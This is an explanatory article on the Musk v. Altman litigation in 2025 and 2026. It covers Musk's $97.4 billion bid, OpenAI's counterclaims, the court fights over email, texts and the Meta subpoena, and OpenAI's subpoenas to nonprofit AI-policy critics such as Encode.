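# Musk v. Altman in 2025: document disputes, subpoenas and depositions before trial

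## The lawsuit, Musk's $97.4 billion bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given it money. He sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman on 5 August 2024, and later added Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The parties spent much of 2025 on discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must exchange relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

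### The founders and the claims

Altman, Brockman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. They wrote into its certificate of incorporation that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk co-chaired the board and gave money. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers put his undisputed donations at more than $44 million, but OPB put his donations at $38 million.

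Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work. According to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against him, the founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars, and Musk demanded to run it, with a majority of the shares and control of the board. When the others refused, he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. They refused that too, and he quit with most of a promised $1 billion unpaid.

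Both sides rely on a September 2017 email in which Musk told his co-founders either to start something of their own or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk uses the exchange as evidence that his donations came with a condition. OpenAI says he wrote the email in anger because he had just failed to get control.

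In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that was controlled by the nonprofit and capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI alleges that Musk knew of the plan beforehand, turned down an offer of shares and raised no objection. He first sued in February 2024, in a California state court. He withdrew that lawsuit in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued in federal court two months later.

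By November 2024 the federal complaint had grown to 26 claims. xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had joined him as plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Altman and Brockman had won Musk's donations by pretending to share his fears about AI, and had then built a network of for-profit companies in which Altman and Microsoft held large stakes. Their claims included breach of charitable trust (the misuse of money given for a stated charitable purpose), breach of contract, fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering.

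### The bid

OpenAI was by then considering a restructuring that would turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 29 November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction to block any such change until trial. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, supported him in a friend-of-the-court brief. Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 February 2025 but did not rule that day.

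Six days later, with the decision still pending, the lawyer who represented Musk in the lawsuit sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy the assets the nonprofit controlled for $97.375 billion in cash. The bidders gave the board until 10 May to respond and asked for access to OpenAI's facilities, books and records, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*. Besides xAI, the bidders included the investment firms Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management and Eight Partners VC, along with others not named in the letter.

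Altman turned the offer down on social media the same day. After a formal review with legal and financial advice, the board unanimously rejected it on 14 February, stating that OpenAI was "not for sale", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI*. Musk's lawyers had meanwhile said that he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That proposal is consistent with both a sincere wish to keep OpenAI a charity and OpenAI's theory that the bid was a tactic to stop the restructuring.

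### The injunction order of 4 March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction. A plaintiff seeking one must normally show probable success at trial, irreparable harm in the meantime, a balance of hardship in their favour and a benefit to the public. Musk and his co-plaintiffs had made four requests, and she found a different weakness in each.

The first concerned an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors such as xAI. The plaintiffs' main evidence was three news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay of little weight, and xAI could not produce a declaration from any investor confirming the story. Altman denied the allegation in a declaration, stating that nobody had made investing in OpenAI conditional on not funding its competitors. He said that certain investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made non-passive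 investments in those competitors. xAI also did not dispute that it had raised more than $11 billion, which weakened its claim of irreparable harm.

Two more requests failed for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The first objected to people serving Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time, but the last of them, a Microsoft employee who was an observer on OpenAI's board, had given up that seat four months before the plaintiffs added the objection to their complaint. The second alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors. California law allows only the attorney general, the corporation and a short list of insiders and authorised persons to bring that claim, and neither Musk nor Zilis still qualified.

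Musk's request to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business came closest to succeeding. No contract or gift document set out terms for his donations, so he relied on emails. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of any commitment to him and called the emails "highly suggestive". But she saw evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, and she judged his chances on the claim "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

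The judge leaned towards Musk on the other questions about that claim. If a charitable trust existed, she wrote, the public interest and the balance of hardship would favour him, and using tax-subsidised donations to fund a conversion would do "significant and irreparable harm". She refused the injunction but offered an early trial in the same order, because the merits were open, the possible harm was serious, and she did not expect the full case to be ready before 2027 or 2028. She proposed to try the conversion claim in autumn 2025, perhaps with the related contract claims, provided the rest of the case waited.

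The judge's decision mentions the bid only in a footnote. OpenAI had argued that Musk could hardly call a transfer of its assets unlawful while offering to buy them. The judge did not need this argument to reach her decision, but she remarked that the bid letter "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

### Two phases

Both sides agreed to a fast track in March. On 4 April Gonzalez Rogers set a jury trial for spring 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025). She also stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. This split the case into two phases, the first covering Musk's donations and what Altman and Brockman had promised in return, and the second covering the antitrust claims and any other claims that could wait. In its formal answer to the complaint,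 filed on 9 April, OpenAI responded to the charitable-trust count but declined to answer the antitrust allegations until the court ordered it to.

On 1 May the judge dismissed Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. In August she dismissed three more claims with prejudice, which barred him from refiling them; two were for racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In January 2026 she sent the charitable-trust claim to trial, writing that the evidence was unclear, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial, leaving unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against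 OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The two phases of the trial are a hearing on liability followed by one on remedies, according to the same article.

OpenAI restructured while the lawsuit was under way. On 5 May 2025 it revised its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Musk's lawyer said the same day that the suit would continue. In October the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit received 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent. Musk had first sued to prevent a conversion, but by the time of trial he was asking the judge to reverse the one that had taken place.

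### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025, three OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit, filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI together with OpenAI's answer. A counterclaim is a claim that a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case.

OpenAI's counterclaims alleged a campaign against the company that began in March 2023, when Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it. Within weeks he had backed a call for a six-month pause on AI systems more advanced than OpenAI's newest model, and his personal lawyer had demanded OpenAI's internal records, saying Musk was a worried former donor. That November he shared with his followers an anonymous letter attacking Altman and Brockman, which OpenAI calls a hoax. The lawsuits came next, followed by letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act against OpenAI, and private advice to investors to stay out of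 Stargate, its data-centre venture. The bid, which OpenAI called a "sham", came last.

OpenAI's account of Musk's conduct covers two years, but both of its legal claims rest on the bid. OpenAI cites the earlier conduct mainly to show a pattern, and therefore a risk that Musk would do something similar again.

OpenAI's first claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI argued that the bid was unfair because Musk meant it to hamper a competitor's fundraising and so reduce competition, which violated the spirit of antitrust law if not its letter. It also argued that the bid was fraudulent because it led the public to believe that Musk wanted to buy the assets, when his aim was to disrupt OpenAI.

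The second claim was tortious interference with prospective economic advantage. A plaintiff must show a relationship likely to bring future economic benefit, the defendant's knowledge of that relationship, deliberate disruption, and resulting harm. The conduct must also be wrongful for some reason apart from the interference. OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers. For the independent wrong, it relied on the Unfair Competition Law, the basis of its first claim, so the second claim as pleaded was unlikely to survive if the first failed.

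The central question was whether the bid was genuine. OpenAI alleged that the letter came with no evidence of financing and that none of the bidders had examined the business. It also took the price to be a joke, a reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science-fiction novel by Iain Banks, from whose books Musk has also taken names for SpaceX rockets. Its best evidence was a television interview with Ron Baron, one of the investors. By OpenAI's account, Baron said he had committed $5 million, about 0.005 per cent of the price, and suggested that the purpose was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The interview is awkward for Musk, but Baron was not testifying, and OpenAI only inferred that he got the idea from Musk. The bidders' failure to examine the business beforehand is weaker evidence, because outsiders could not have studied OpenAI's private accounts and the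 letter asked to see them.

OpenAI claimed that it had already spent money on advisers and staff time to evaluate the offer. The other harm it claimed was mostly in the future and harder to measure. Under that spring's restructuring plan, the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the business for shares in the new corporation, which might require someone to value that interest. A public offer of $97.4 billion set a minimum for that value. OpenAI said that this caused confusion and might raise its cost of capital. On its face, however, a higher valuation would have helped the nonprofit, one of the three entities suing. OpenAI asked for restitution, damages in an amount to be proved at trial, punitive damages, and an injunction against further interference.

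Musk moved in May to dismiss the counterclaims, or at least to postpone them. In the motion, which MLex summarised in *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), his main defence was that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine and California's litigation privilege protected his communications with officials and opposing counsel. The doctrine generally makes people immune from liability for petitioning the government, including the courts, and the privilege shields most statements made in connection with a lawsuit. His lawyers also called the fraud theory "circular", according to Mealey's in *Musk* (2025).

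Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed on 12 August. She held that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk and his lawyer's promotion of the bid in the press, because it was too far removed from advocacy in court, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, likewise described the surviving claims as based on the public release of the letter. The judge did not find that the bid was a sham, because the only question at that stage was whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong.

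No jury had decided OpenAI's case about the bid by the end of the 2026 trial. After the verdict, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that an appeal should go ahead without waiting for the claims and counterclaims that the judge had not expedited, according to Local News Matters. So OpenAI's case and Musk's antitrust claims were both still pending in May 2026.

### How discovery works

Complaints and counterclaims are allegations that lawyers sign but usually nobody swears to. Each side uses discovery to look for evidence that supports its own allegations or undermines the other side's.

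In American federal courts, one party can send another a written request for documents, which the recipient has 30 days to answer or oppose. A party can also normally send another up to 25 interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient must answer in writing under oath. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, usually for no more than one day of seven hours, and keep a transcript and often a video. Each side can take ten depositions unless the judge allows more. To get documents or testimony from a non-party, a person or organisation that is neither suing nor being sued, a lawyer issues a subpoena, a formal demand backed by the court's authority. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient, who can object to the subpoena.

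The same test applies to all of these. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, free of legal privilege, and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide whether a request is proportional, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of the request outweighs its likely benefit.

Because the claims were to be tried in phases, a party that asked for antitrust material after April 2025 could expect the objection that no trial on those claims was in sight, while a request about the founders' promises in 2015 concerned a central issue in phase one. OpenAI's counterclaims put Musk's motives for the bid in dispute, and OpenAI soon sought evidence of them. One of the twelve defences OpenAI listed in April 2025 was the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, which also made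 it relevant what Musk had known about OpenAI's plans and when.

When one side withholds material, the other can file a motion to compel, asking a judge to order its production. Gonzalez Rogers, the district judge, ruled on the claims and set the schedule, but referred discovery disputes to Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson. A party that lost before Hixson could ask her to review the ruling, but under the federal rules she could set it aside only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

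## Disputes over documents: Musk's email, Altman's firing and Meta

The main disputes over documents ran from June to September 2025. Each side wanted records that the other would not hand over, and OpenAI also sought documents from two of Musk's associates and from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

### Musk's phone and company email

On 20 June OpenAI complained to Gonzalez Rogers that Musk and his lawyers did "not plan to collect any documents from Musk". It said they were refusing to collect email from his accounts at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. OpenAI said this had forced it to subpoena the companies, and that Musk's lawyers were now helping them resist.

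Musk's lawyers called these statements false two days later. They told the judge that they had searched his email and were now searching his mobile phone, and that he "does not use a computer". They argued that Tesla and SpaceX held their own email and were not parties to the case. The lawyers said they were helping the companies choose search terms and decide whose mailboxes to search, and expected documents soon. They said SpaceX had to take part because it works with NASA and the armed forces and knows which of its records are sensitive. They called the issue "entirely academic" because OpenAI would get the same documents whoever sent them.

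A party in federal court must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include records that someone else stores. If Musk controlled his company mailboxes, he had to produce the relevant emails himself and answer to the judge for any gaps. If he did not, OpenAI had to subpoena each company, and each could raise its own objections.

Hixson ruled on 1 July that Musk controlled his business email accounts. Because Musk was a high-level executive at the companies, third parties did not hold the emails and he was responsible for producing them, according to Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025).

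The ruling helped OpenAI again in 2026, in a different lawsuit. X Corp., Musk's social media company, and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, alleging that Apple's exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI asked for Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email there too. Musk was not personally a plaintiff in Texas, so his side had a better argument than in California. Lawyers for X and xAI said that they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and that their clients did not control the email, 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI replied that xAI's own finance chief had written to Musk about xAI business at his SpaceX address.

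Magistrate Judge Hal Ray sided with OpenAI on 13 May. In his *Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026), he reasoned that a company controls an outside account when an executive uses it for the company's business. He cited Hixson's finding that Musk controlled his email at Tesla and SpaceX, and gave X and xAI until 3 June to produce what was relevant. They objected, and the district judge overruled them. According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026), the judge saw reason to believe that Musk had used his other companies' email for X or xAI business. MLex reported that, by OpenAI's count, X and xAI had until then produced ten emails written by Musk and two of his text exchanges.

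### Altman's firing and OpenAI's plans

Musk won a ruling of his own in July, when Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's firing. The board had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that Hixson considered the documents relevant to the charitable-trust and fraud claims. The firing came more than five years after Musk left the board, so documents about it were unlikely to prove what anyone had promised him. But they could show whether the nonprofit's directors still trusted Altman to pursue its mission, and Musk's case depended on the allegation that Altman had abandoned it.

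Hixson also allowed Musk to seek evidence that Altman and Brockman had conflicts of interest, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). He made no finding that any conflicts existed. Musk's lawyers had alleged in June that Altman used private entities, among them Altman Family LLC, to invest covertly in companies that did business with OpenAI. They had subpoenaed those entities and asked why OpenAI should not produce the entities' documents if Musk had to answer for his companies' email.

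The July decision also helped OpenAI. Musk accused the company of breaking a contract that it said had never existed, and Hixson told him to produce the documents that would prove there was one. Proof of the contract was a weak point in Musk's case, because he had so far relied on emails.

OpenAI also withheld some documents about its planned restructuring and blacked out parts of others, claiming a "business strategy privilege". Musk's lawyers replied that the few courts to recognise such a privilege had applied it only during a live corporate takeover, and that none was under way (MLex, *Musk says OpenAI should be forced to produce business strategy documents*, 2025). OpenAI argued that the documents could influence future takeover bids by Musk or future investments by Microsoft. The magistrate judge rejected that argument on 9 September and ordered OpenAI to produce the documents, according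 to Koenig's *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* (2025). OpenAI's position was awkward because it sought protection against a future Musk bid while alleging in its own suit that his last one was a sham. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a competitor could misuse the plans whether or not he meant to buy anything.

Gonzalez Rogers later limited what the jury could hear about the firing. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, and Musk asked her to exclude the firm's findings. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which the company relied. She expected to exclude the press release announcing the results because it would have required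 a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

### Birchall and Zilis

OpenAI also wanted the messages of Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive and the mother of four of Musk's children. Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had joined Musk's complaint in 2024. OpenAI's lawyers called her "a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's co-founders", according to Gizmodo's *It's Getting Ugly*. They cited her part in the 2017 talks about a restructuring that would have given Musk a large stake. Her messages might therefore support OpenAI's claim that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company.

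In June, Musk's lawyers declined to accept a deposition subpoena for Birchall, saying they had no authority to do so. By early September, OpenAI had subpoenaed Musk's associates Birchall and Zilis for their electronic messages, and it told the court that neither had complied. It accused them of a "repeated failure to honor commitments" and of misreporting their progress. Both admitted delays in collecting Birchall's texts and Zilis's Gmail messages but said the work was moving forward, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025).

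OpenAI asked for an order giving the pair 72 hours to hand over the messages. Under the order, either one who missed the deadline would have to sit for a preliminary deposition as well as the main one. Musk's lawyers answered that nobody should have to testify twice, and that the court could postpone the depositions if the messages were late. They also said the pair had already handed over large numbers of texts and emails. Hixson asked for a progress report before deciding, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Takes Aim at Elon Musk's Baby Mama in Legal Showdown* reported.

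On 22 September, in the week Musk was due to be deposed, the court found that he had been unreasonably slow to produce his texts with Birchall and Zilis, and ordered all three to search every message among them, according to Swift (2025), in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*. Swift called this a rare step. Lawyers usually agree on a list of search terms and review only the messages that contain them. That method can miss much in texts between close associates, who may discuss a subject at length without naming it.

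OpenAI (2026) later quoted harsher passages from the same order in a brief for the Texas case. According to the brief, the court wrote that Musk's lawyers had "not been transparent in their handling of the document productions" and, of his text messages, that "something has likely gone significantly wrong". OpenAI chose these extracts to discredit an opponent, and it shortened the second, so the quotation does not show whether the court suspected deletion or only a careless search.

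OpenAI's explanation was that messages had been deleted. Its brief relied on a sworn declaration by a former finance chief of xAI, who had worked there from April to July 2025, while the California lawsuit was pending. He stated that he and Musk had discussed business only on the messaging services Signal and XChat, and that Musk had set the messages to disappear within a week. He did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents for the lawsuit against OpenAI. His account was first-hand, but he had since joined OpenAI, and he described xAI's business messages, not Musk's texts with Birchall and Zilis. In Twitter's 2022 lawsuit against Musk, a Delaware court had concluded that the people holding his records had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves.

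A federal judge unsealed one of the exchanges with Zilis while OpenAI was still pressing her and Musk for more, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk*.

### The Meta subpoena

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, and Meta objected on 2 July. According to Quartz, OpenAI said the two companies had discussed the objections four times. On 21 August they took the dispute to court in a filing that set out both sides' arguments.

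The filing made public that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the bid. According to OpenAI, Musk said in sworn answers that he had discussed possible financing or investments with Zuckerberg, Meenaktshi and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI acknowledged that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent or taken part in the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

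OpenAI asked the court to make Meta produce its documents about any actual or contemplated bid for OpenAI or its assets. The request covered Meta's messages with Musk and the other bidders and its internal discussions. OpenAI also wanted what Meta had written about any restructuring or recapitalisation of OpenAI. It argued that the material would help reveal the motives for the bid, and it described Musk and Meta as two of its most significant competitors.

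OpenAI cited an order of 9 July. OpenAI said the court had found the bid relevant to the first phase of the case because bidding for OpenAI's assets "may be inconsistent" with Musk's theories of liability. Gonzalez Rogers had made a similar point in a footnote to her March order refusing the injunction. On this reasoning, the bid was also part of OpenAI's defence, so the company did not have to wait for its counterclaims to be tried.

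Meta replied that OpenAI should seek the documents from Musk and xAI, who were parties to the case, before turning to a company that was not. It called the request "overly burdensome" and argued that its files could contain no evidence of coordination because it had not joined the bid. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* that Meta said OpenAI could ask the companies that did join for any correspondence with Meta. Meta also argued that its employees' internal communications were irrelevant, and it objected to the request about OpenAI's restructuring even though OpenAI had already narrowed it.

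Meta had a strong argument that a party should normally be asked for documents first. Its argument about coordination was weaker, because an investor who turns down a deal may still have heard why the buyer wants it. Musk's lawyers had said that he and xAI had few documents about the bid because they had mostly discussed it aloud. If so, a note written inside Meta after a conversation with Musk might have been the only record made at the time of what he said.

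Musk's lawyers joined the dispute on 26 August, asking the court to block the request to Meta. They said he and xAI had already given OpenAI their documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" had no bearing on the current phase. OpenAI denied that its requests were "expansive" or "sprawling" and said they covered "weeks, not years". OpenAI added that if the bidders had mostly talked and written little down, it had even more need to question Musk, a representative of xAI and the co-bidders under oath, Malay Mail reported.

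Before the end of the month, the magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, finding that it had to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The ruling is compatible with the July order, because evidence about the bid could be relevant to the first phase without justifying every further request OpenAI wanted to make. But it delayed OpenAI's work on its counterclaims, because the company now had to wait to investigate what Musk had told a potential backer.

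### The bid evidence in 2026

Messages between Musk and Zuckerberg nevertheless reached the court file, and the public saw them in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, described an exchange from 3 February 2025. Zuckerberg wrote first. He praised the progress of DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort Musk was leading, and said Meta's teams were ready to remove posts that threatened DOGE staff or exposed their personal details. Musk asked in reply whether Zuckerberg would join him and others in bidding for "the OpenAI IP" (intellectual property). Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk proposed to call the next day.

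That next day was 4 February, when Gonzalez Rogers heard Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion. Musk's lawyer sent the letter of intent six days later. Both the timing and the invitation to another competitor fit OpenAI's theory that the bid was a tactic in the lawsuit. But the message is also some evidence that Musk was trying to raise money for a purchase, since he would have had little need of a wealthy partner for a sham bid. Whatever the two men said on the phone would be better evidence than the texts.

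Musk's lawyers tried to keep such messages from the jury. They argued that his exchanges with Zuckerberg about politics and the lawsuit were irrelevant to his claims, and that OpenAI wanted to use them only to stir up hostility towards him. In a separate motion, they asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all evidence about the bid, Grok and xAI's business practices.

She granted that motion only in part on 25 March. In her pretrial order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly xAI's corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and possible financial incentives were in dispute. But she would not let the trial become an inquiry into the details of xAI's articles of incorporation. She also rejected Musk's grounds for excluding the deposition testimony and 14 exhibits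 attached to the motion. She discussed xAI as a competitor but did not separately explain how much the jury could hear about the bid.

The bid came up at trial on 30 April, during OpenAI's cross-examination of Musk. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers "opened the door" to wide-ranging evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document. In an American trial, a side that lets in evidence on a restricted subject can lose the right to keep out more of it. Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial to question Musk's lawyers about the bid.

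The next day she criticised Marc Toberoff, the lawyer who had sent the letter of intent in 2025, for drawing out testimony about the bid that she called a "waste of time". She also told him not to "throw young lawyers under the bus", because he had been slow to acknowledge his own role, according to *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026).

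## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In August 2025, while OpenAI and Meta were arguing over documents about the bid, OpenAI began to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven nonprofits, none of them parties to the case, had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind their campaigns, but several recipients thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

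### The seven organisations

In August, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the AI policy group that had supported Musk's request for an injunction. Encode also worked on SB 53, a California bill that required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. On 19 August, OpenAI sent a process server to the home of Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. The Midas Project had also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, that asked OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring.

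The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had published the 2023 call for a six-month pause that Musk backed. OpenAI served subpoenas on its president, Max Tegmark, in August and on the institute on 2 October. The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation, was urging California's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The foundation belonged to a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) reports that the coalition had grown to more than 60 organisations.

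The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which opposed OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model, had received a subpoena by September, when the San Francisco Standard first reported on the matter. By 20 October, the San Francisco Foundation, the online campaigning group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had also disclosed subpoenas. Ekō had campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and LASST had taken part in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is sharply critical of the company, reproduces posts in which Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, described both campaigns.

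### Encode's brief

Encode had the clearest connection to the lawsuit. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, dated 27 December 2024, supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the conversion to a for-profit business, and took no side on his antitrust complaints.

Encode argued that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to advance its charitable mission. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance any public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and they owe no duty to the public. Encode said the change to a public benefit corporation would put two safeguards at risk. One was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The other was the nonprofit board's power to cancel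 all investors' equity if safety required it.

Encode also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell to a for-profit company at any price. That argument applied equally to the bid Musk made six weeks later, so it would be odd if he had secretly arranged the brief.

Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell backed the position in a press release from Encode (2024). The court accepted the brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*.

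Encode's lawyers stated in the brief that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had contributed money to prepare it. Page argued that OpenAI needed only to read this statement to learn who had paid. But the statement covered funding for that brief, not Encode's general funding, so it did not fully answer OpenAI's question.

### What OpenAI asked for

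Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests in the Encode subpoena in October. Five concerned Musk. OpenAI asked for documents on any role he had in founding Encode, its lobbying and public statements about OpenAI, its work on the lawsuit, or the open letter on transparency. It also asked about gifts or loans from him. Two of the five also covered Zuckerberg, Meta and the Future of Life Institute.

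The requests about Musk were plausibly relevant to the case. OpenAI's counterclaims describe a campaign by Musk against the company, and proof that he had secretly paid its critics would fit that account. Page thought the subpoenas were improper but accepted that OpenAI could seek such evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. However, the legal basis for both counterclaims is the bid, and OpenAI could have asked Musk first whom he had funded.

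Another request covered the bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI. The request was relevant to the counterclaims, but a policy group with three full-time employees was unlikely to have documents about a takeover offer. The magistrate judge also postponed further discovery on the bid that same month.

OpenAI also asked for documents "sufficient to show" everyone who had given Encode money, how much and when, so an accurate list might have been enough. Asking about all donors, rather than only Musk, could reveal someone who had given on his behalf, but it would also reveal every donor who had nothing to do with him.

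Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether their backers held direct stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That aim explains why OpenAI asked about all donors, but it goes beyond the lawsuit. A donor's shares in another AI company had no bearing on what Altman had promised Musk or on whether Musk's bid was genuine.

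Political groups have some constitutional protection against requests of this kind. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a demand for a campaign's internal communications. Under its ruling, if a campaign shows that disclosure would discourage people from taking part, the other side must prove that the material is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must tailor its request carefully. thezvi cited the case in arguing against OpenAI's requests.

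The requests about OpenAI's structure were harder to defend under any test. OpenAI asked Encode for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or organisation and any possible change to them. It made similar demands of Midas and the San Francisco Foundation. For groups that had campaigned on the restructuring, these requests covered most of their work on OpenAI. Yet outsiders' emails about the restructuring in 2025 were unlikely to show what the founders had promised Musk or whether they had kept those promises.

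The same emails could have been useful to OpenAI outside court, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to approve its restructuring and some of the groups were lobbying them. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the subpoena sent to the foundation was "clearly a fishing expedition" to find out its strategy.

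The request that drew the most criticism was for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". No claim or counterclaim concerned the bill. OpenAI's lawyers said the request included coordination with Musk, but they did not limit it to him. OpenAI also reportedly asked LASST for its communications about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed in 2024, and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. AB 501 did concern the subject of Musk's lawsuit, but lobbying for it could not settle whether the conversion broke a promise to him.

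### Nathan Calvin and Encode

OpenAI issued two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates them to early August. Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with a subpoena. He told Field that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

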